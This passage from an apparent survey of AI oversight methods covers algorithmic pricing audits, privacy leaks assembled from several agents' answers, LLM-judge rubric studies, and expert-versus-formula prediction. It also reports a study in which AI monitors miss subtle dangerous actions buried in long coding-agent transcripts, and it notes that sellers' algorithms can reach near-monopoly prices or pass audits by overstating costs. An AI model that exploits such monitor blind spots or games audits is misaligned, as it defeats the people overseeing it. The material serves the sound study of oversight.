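A regulator would still need to know what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. The 2024 method required algorithms to try every possible price occasionally, so that the data would include this. In 2025 Hartline and colleagues relaxed the requirement by having the auditor assume the highest calibrated regret that fits the available data.

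They also point out that a seller can pass by overstating its costs. If the seller in the example claims a cost of $8, its apparent profit at $10 is 5 × $2 = $10. Undercutting at $9 would also give 10 × $1 = $10, so its regret appears to be zero. A regulator would have to decide what range of costs is believable in that industry.

Auditors have to check every seller. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed in 2024 that near-monopoly prices can arise when one seller uses an algorithm that keeps its simple regret low and the other then sets its prices to suit that algorithm. Neither has to threaten the other. An auditor who checked only the first seller's simple regret would find nothing wrong.

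Overseeing agents one at a time can therefore still work, even when the group behaves unlike any member tested alone. The audit judges one seller at a time, but it uses many rounds of real interaction, including the other seller's prices. It also needs a profit figure for every alternative. Nobody could have calculated the regret of the agents with the shared notebook, because nobody knew what the techniques those agents didn't look for would have achieved.

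### Private facts put together from harmless answers

Agents can also reveal more together than any of them reveals alone. Suppose a company has three AI agents that answer staff questions. The room-booking agent reports that employee 417 has room 12 every Tuesday at three. The events-calendar agent reports that an addiction counsellor sees clients in room 12 on Tuesdays. The staff-directory agent reports that employee 417 is Dana. Someone who asks all three learns that Dana is probably seeing an addiction counsellor, although no single agent had that information and each gave an ordinary answer.

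The danger is older than language models. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together could single out 87% of people in the United States, although each fact alone applies to thousands of people or more.

Vaidehi Patil, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal studied the problem for AI agents in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025). In their tests, each agent held different information, and an adversary questioned the agents in turn and combined their answers. They also included cases where the combined answers led only to a harmless conclusion, so that agents couldn't earn a perfect score by refusing every question.

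They compared several defences. Asking the agents to reason step by step blocked only about 39% of the sensitive requests. Having each agent consider what the questioner might be trying to find out, and how its answer could be used, blocked up to 97%, but also made the agents less helpful with harmless requests. For example, the booking agent can suspect that somebody wants to know about Dana's health, but it may also suspect harmless questions, because it can imagine a bad use for almost any booking.

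In the third defence, the agents shared a record of what they had already revealed and voted on whether to answer. This defence scored highest, at 79.8%, on a measure that counted both protection and usefulness. The shared record gives each agent evidence it lacks on its own. If the record shows that the questioner already knows whose number is 417 and what happens in room 12, the booking agent has a specific reason to refuse, and it can keep answering everyone else.

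Sometimes a running total can replace the vote. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise to published statistics so that one answer can change the odds of any guess about a person by at most a factor of e^ε. After k answers, the factor is at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, one answer changes the odds by no more than about 11%, but fifty could change them by a factor of 148. An operator can therefore set a limit on the total, kε, and stop answering when it is reached. This works for averages and counts, which are still useful with a little noise, but it wouldn't work for the staff directory, which has to give Dana's real name.

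Sharing a record also creates a new risk. Without the record, an intruder who wanted to know about Dana had to question three agents and combine their answers. The record holds everything the agents have revealed in one place, so the operator has to protect it more carefully than any of the original sources.

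## Which ways of judging the whole work

Most of the remedies so far depend on a person or a model judging many parts together, and that judgement can be wrong too. When maintainers reviewed human-written changes that their own projects had already merged, they accepted only about 68% of them. But OpenAI overruled testers who were uneasy about the GPT-4o update, and the testers turned out to be right. Psychologists have compared overall impressions with formulas since the 1950s, and AI researchers now run similar comparisons on LLM judges.

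### One rubric or many separate checks

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of having a language model grade open-ended work:

- Single rubric: the model reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- List of items: the model checks each required item in a separate request, and a program adds up the results.
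- Criteria decomposition: a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and a program sets their weights.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the grading starts.
- Prompt optimisation: a program searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on practice examples.

The tests covered five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four collections of expert-graded work. The error is the average distance between the model's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. Each collection was tested with only one of the two methods that split the rubric. The table averages the errors of the five models.

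| Graded work | Single rubric | Split rubric | Models that did better with the single rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 12.9% | 15.6% (criteria) | 5 of 5 |
| Chatbots' replies to harmful requests | 11.9% | 25.7% (criteria) | 5 of 5 |
| Agents' attempts to order DNA | 5.8% | 9.2% (items) | 5 of 5 |
| Answers about biology | 16.8% | 14.6% (items) | 2 of 5 |

The study's best-known result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing a better model with weaker ones that used the same single rubric. The reduction therefore shows the value of a better model. The evidence against splitting is in the table.

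The table is also inconclusive, because some of the extra error from criteria decomposition may come from bad weights. The program that set the weights had only artificial examples to learn from, and Dev and colleagues suspect that it fitted them too closely. The experts' procedure also matters. They had given each essay one overall score, but for biology they had a separate list of 1 to 22 items for each question, and biology was the only collection where splitting helped on average.

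It most helped the weakest grader there, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. These results fit the argument in *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026) that only a strong judge can reliably combine many qualities into one number.

More elaborate instructions often made grading less accurate. On the replies to harmful requests, metaprompting raised the average error from 12% to 45%. With the simple method, a single rubric, GPT-4.1 graded essays slightly more accurately than three non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

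### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Earlier comparisons often failed to separate the effect of splitting answers into parts from the effect of more detailed instructions. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave every judge instructions of similar detail. Each judge compared an answer with a reference text and decided whether the reference supported it fully, partly or not at all. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported.

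One version of the judge split the answer into claims and looked for each in the reference. Another split the reference into claims and looked for each in the answer. A third followed a written rubric and gave one overall verdict without splitting either text. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right verdict on three sets of 400 answers.

| Faulty answers in the set | Split the answer | Overall verdict | Split the reference |
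|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Half of the answers to an ambiguous question (ASQA) | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Half of a long list (QAMPARI) | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The methods differed most on ASQA. Every claim in half an answer can be true, so a judge that goes through the answer's claims has no list of what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the half answers when it split the answer into claims, about 47% when it gave an overall verdict and 87% when it split the reference instead. The gap remained when the judges that split the answer were told to consider completeness. All the methods did well on misconceptions, which contradict the reference.

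A fourth version split both texts. On ASQA it did better than the overall verdict but worse than splitting the reference alone, and it cost the most.

These scores depend on a strict definition of a complete answer. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers more leniently. For example, Zhang considered one answer fully supported even though it gave only the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, while the reference also covered its passage through Congress. Under the new labels, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 54 answers when it split the answer, 52 when it gave an overall verdict and 50 when it split the reference. This reversed the ranking, although differences of two answers from one person's labels are weak evidence.

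### Why separate checks did better in law

The best-known result in favour of splitting comes from the company Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, had legal editors write 224 questions with reference answers. The editors separated the information that an answer must contain from information that is merely helpful. The method, DeCE, then scores a model's answer in two ways:

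1. An LLM judge lists the claims in the answer and checks each against the reference. The share that the reference supports is the precision, P.
2. The judge lists the required points in the reference and checks whether the answer covers them. The share covered is the recall, R.

To compare methods, the researchers combined the two into

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives recall more weight. If the reference supports four of an answer's six claims and the answer covers three of four required points, P is 0.67, R is 0.75 and F2 is 0.73.

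DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with the experts' scores, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The scores from a judge that gave each answer an overall grade from 0 to 4 correlated at only 0.35. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on its own models, the company still presents DeCE as its method for judging legal answers.

However, the comparison favours DeCE, because the experts also judged precision and recall separately and the researchers combined their verdicts with the same F2 formula. The overall grades might have agreed better with the experts' overall opinions. The expert scores also cover just 100 answers, each scored by one expert, so it is unknown how far two experts would have agreed.

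Splitting alone doesn't explain DeCE's success. RAGChecker, a rival method, also splits both texts into claims, but its correlation was 0.38. RAGChecker treats all claims as equally important, while DeCE uses the editors' decisions about what is required. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) similarly cites a study of code in which rubrics written for each question worked far better than general ones.

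### What could reconcile the results

In all three studies, a method tended to do best when the people who set the standard had worked in a similar way. An overall score predicted overall essay grades, a list predicted grades from a list, and precision and recall predicted precision and recall. The results therefore partly measure how similar two procedures are, and are weaker evidence of which one better finds real faults.

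The rule for combining the checks matters too. If a text must pass every check, a judge's mistakes accumulate, as they did with the summaries of novels. A few mistakes change the score only slightly when a program adds up the results instead, which may be why weak models got better at grading biology when they checked one item at a time.

Separate checks also help a developer find where a judge is unreliable. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two LLM judges check reports by three research agents against 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items, so splitting a rubric doesn't make its harder criteria easy to judge.

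The same study tested how well Gemini 3 Flash detects chatbot replies that are too short or too long. It detected 70% of the replies labelled too short and 14% of those labelled too long. Adding a criterion against padding to the medical rubrics might therefore have helped less than one would expect.

### Formulas compared with expert impressions

The main objection to holistic judgement comes from psychology. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well clinicians and statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a patient would recover. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

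Later reviews confirmed this on a larger scale. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

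The difference is larger in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 17 studies in which experts and formulas used the same information about applicants. The experts' predictions correlated with later job performance at 0.28 and the formulas' predictions at 0.44, although the experts often knew the job and the organisation well.

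The formula doesn't need good weights. Robyn Dawes reported in 1979 that a university admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with lecturers' later ratings of the students. An equally weighted sum of three facts about each applicant had a correlation of 0.48. Changing the weights often makes little difference because good qualities tend to go together. If two test scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, their sum has a correlation of 0.98 with a sum that counts the first score twice.

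Kuncel and colleagues explain the experts' disadvantage with the lens model, which breaks down the accuracy of a judge, r, as

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcome. Rₛ is how consistently the judge follows any weighted sum, and G is how well the judge's usual weighting agrees with the best one. C covers insight beyond the sum, and is high if the judge departs from the usual weighting in the cases where the best sum is wrong, and in the right direction.

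Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, G is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.75 and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36. A program that applied the judge's own usual weights in every case would have Rₛ = 1 and an accuracy of 0.48, and the best formula would reach 0.6. Researchers have repeatedly found that such a program predicts better than the judge it copies. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is usually zero or very small, so inconsistency makes experts less accurate and has almost no benefit.

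This is strong evidence against relying on impressions when the parts roughly add up. But it doesn't cover cases like the exclusive-or, where a weighted sum predicts nothing and Rₑ is 0. A weighted sum also can't predict the answers of a judge who knows the exclusive-or rule, so Rₛ is 0 too. C is 1, and the equation gives r = 1. Studies in which a sum already predicts fairly well can't show how experts would do on combinations like the one in Mei's spa booking.

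For Kuncel and colleagues, though, a formula can be a decision tree as well as a sum, and a tree can include a rule about a combination such as pregnancy and hot water. Their evidence favours applying the same rule to every case. Once somebody has identified a dangerous combination, writing it into a rule is probably safer than trusting each reviewer to notice it.

Rules still miss exceptions that nobody foresaw. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should overrule the formula. But people too often mistake ordinary cases for such exceptions, which is one reason their predictions are worse on average than those of formulas.

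These studies differ from AI oversight in two further ways. First, their formulas predicted an outcome that somebody measured later, such as job performance, but when the question is whether maintainers would accept a change, their verdict is itself the outcome. Second, a formula that predicts well can stop doing so once developers train a model to score well on it, as happened with the medical rubrics.

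### Comparing two wholes at a time

An overall score is hard to give consistently because judges differ in how strict they are. In comparative judgement, a judge sees two pieces of work and says only which is better. A lenient judge might add s points to both scores, a and b, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because (a + s) − (b + s) = a − b. Louis Thurstone set out the theory in 1927, and examiners have since used the method for work such as school essays.

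A common statistical model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each piece of work a quality on one scale. If A has quality a and B has quality b, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Two essays of equal quality each win half the time. An essay that leads by 1 in quality has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. The odds that A beats B are e^(a − b), where a and b are their qualities, so multiplying the odds of A against B by the odds of B against C gives the odds of A against C. Suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons (odds of 3) and B beats C in 12 of 20 (odds of 1.5). The model then predicts odds of 4.5 for A against C, or an 82% chance, even if no judge has compared them. With many essays, a program finds the qualities that best fit all the results together.

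Researchers usually report how reliable the scale is with

reliability = (variance of the estimated qualities − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated qualities.

If the estimated qualities have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.8, the reliability is 3.2/4 = 0.8. In a 2019 review of many such assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7 required about 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.9 required 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two pieces, so 100 essays with 12 comparisons each need 600 comparisons in total.

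The reliability figure can be misleading. To save time, some software uses earlier results to choose pairs that seem close in quality. Tom Bramley showed in 2015 that this can produce high reliability even when the judges' choices are random. High reliability also doesn't mean the choices are right. If all the judges preferred longer answers, for example, the scale would reliably measure length rather than quality.

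An LLM judge's choice can also depend on which answer comes first. In Zhang's tests, swapping the order changed at most 4% of the choices, and the judges picked the better answer at least 94% of the time. But the pairs were easy to judge, such as a complete answer and half of it, and each set had only 20 to 25 pairs.

Comparisons also don't provide a pass mark, because one answer ranks first even if all of them are dangerous. An overseer can partly solve this by including examples of known quality, and examples seem to help LLM judges in general. In *SCAN* (2025), a DeepSeek-R1 judge that scored answers one at a time was right 56.9% of the time. Splitting the score into separate qualities raised this to 61.3%, and choosing those qualities after comparing answers from several models raised it to 64.7%. Also giving the judge baseline answers raised it to 69.6%.

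### Reading a whole transcript

When an agent has worked for hours, even reading the whole record is difficult. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested how well language models find dangerous actions in coding agents' transcripts. Such transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but few earlier tests had gone beyond 100,000. Martin and Roger used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors and adjusted the instructions so that fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts raised an alarm.

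The monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when those actions appeared alone. Tests on short transcripts therefore overstate how well a monitor will do on long ones.

Each of these actions was visible in one short stretch of the transcript, so a separate check of that stretch could have caught it. The monitors had all the evidence but failed to pick it out, much like the agents in the spa example. Martin and Roger didn't test harm an agent spreads over many actions, which they expect to be even harder to detect.

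Letting the monitor reason for longer usually improved detection. Running it repeatedly as the work went on gave it more chances to notice an action soon after it happened. Adding reminders throughout the transcript of what to look for helped it catch obvious attacks, but not subtle ones surrounded by long stretches of harmless work. Fine-tuning a model on artificial examples worked well on very similar tests but had little or no benefit on others.

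Repeated checks also take more computation. Suppose an agent takes 800 actions of 1,000 tokens each. Reading everything once at the end takes 800,000 tokens. Rereading the whole history after each action takes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 800), or about 320 million tokens, about 400 times as many. Checking after every 50 actions takes 6.8 million, or 8.5 times as many as one reading. Storing earlier computations can reduce the computation needed for repeated checks. More checks also produce more false alarms, though fewer than independent checks would, because they read much of the same text.

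Long histories also affect the agents themselves. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that search agents with long histories tend to answer too early and with less certainty, and that managing what stays in the history reduces the problem.

### Scoring the parts first and the whole last

Daniel Kahneman combined the two approaches as a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. As he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), interviewers had been forming overall impressions of recruits that were almost useless for predicting how they would do as soldiers. Kahneman had the interviewers ask factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and score each trait before moving to the next. The interviewers complained that this turned them into robots, so he added a last step. They closed their eyes, imagined the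 recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the final overall score predicted it about as well as the sum did. So an overall impression could be useful once the interviewer had collected and scored the facts.

The order matters because of the halo effect, in which one striking quality colours a judge's view of all the others. If an interviewer likes a recruit at once, the later scores may only repeat that first impression. In 2019 Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a similar procedure for business decisions:

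1. Before looking at the options, decide which qualities matter.
2. Have people assess each quality separately, from facts, and without knowing the other assessments where possible.
3. Compare the option with similar cases on each quality.
4. Discuss the overall decision only when all the assessments are complete, with the scores in view.

Much of the support for this procedure comes from job interviews. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that ratings from structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers in a set way, correlate with job performance at 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. This is good evidence for assessing the parts carefully, but it doesn't show that a final impression predicts better than the sum of the scores. In the army it didn't, and Kuncel and colleagues' results suggest that adding a final impression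 often makes predictions worse.

The experiments with LLM judges don't test the procedure well either. Zhang's instructions asked for the verdict before the list of claims, so a judge may have decided before checking anything. The overall judge in Yu and colleagues' study came closer, because it had to look for missing information, wrong citations and other listed faults before it gave a grade. It still did poorly, but the standard it was measured against favoured separate scores.

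The last step is most likely to help when a case contains something the separate scores don't cover, like the professor's broken leg. An overseer could find out how often that happens by recording the formula's result and the overall verdict separately, requiring a reason whenever they differ, and later checking which was right. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the reviewers are catching real exceptions or just being inconsistent.

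The table compares these methods with the main remedies from the earlier cases.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula over separate scores | Faults that add up | Combinations and exceptions not in the formula | Low once written | Strong for predictions about people, limited for AI |
| Conjunctive grouping | A missing essential point in a group | Faults not on the list, and partial answers if the judge is lenient | Low | Moderate, mostly from medical answers |
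| Check on a named relation, as in DoveScore | The wrong order of events | Relations that nobody named | Moderate | Moderate, from one benchmark |
| One overall verdict with a rubric | Poor fit, and some faults not on the list | Many omissions, and details that a weak judge overlooks | Very low for a model, high for an expert | Mixed, and dependent on how experts set the standard |
| Splitting the reference into required points | Omissions | False or needless additions | 28% to 69% more tokens than one verdict in Zhang's tests | Strong for strict completeness, weak for general quality |
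| Comparing pairs | Differences in quality that are hard to put into words | Faults that both pieces share | 10 to 14 comparisons per piece for a reliability of 0.7 | Strong for consistency, weaker for correctness |
| One reading of a long transcript | Harm that depends on several actions | Single dangerous actions among much harmless work | One long reading | Good evidence of the weakness, from three frontier models |
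| Repeated checks and reminders | More of the obvious dangerous actions | Many subtle ones | Several to hundreds of times one reading | Limited, from one study |
| Hierarchical summarisation | Patterns across many interactions | Details that the summaries leave out | Moderate | Limited, with few figures on missed cases |
| Parts first, overall verdict last | Listed faults and some unforeseen exceptions | Faults that neither the scores nor the final judge notice | High for people, moderate for models | Good for the separate scores, weak for the final verdict |
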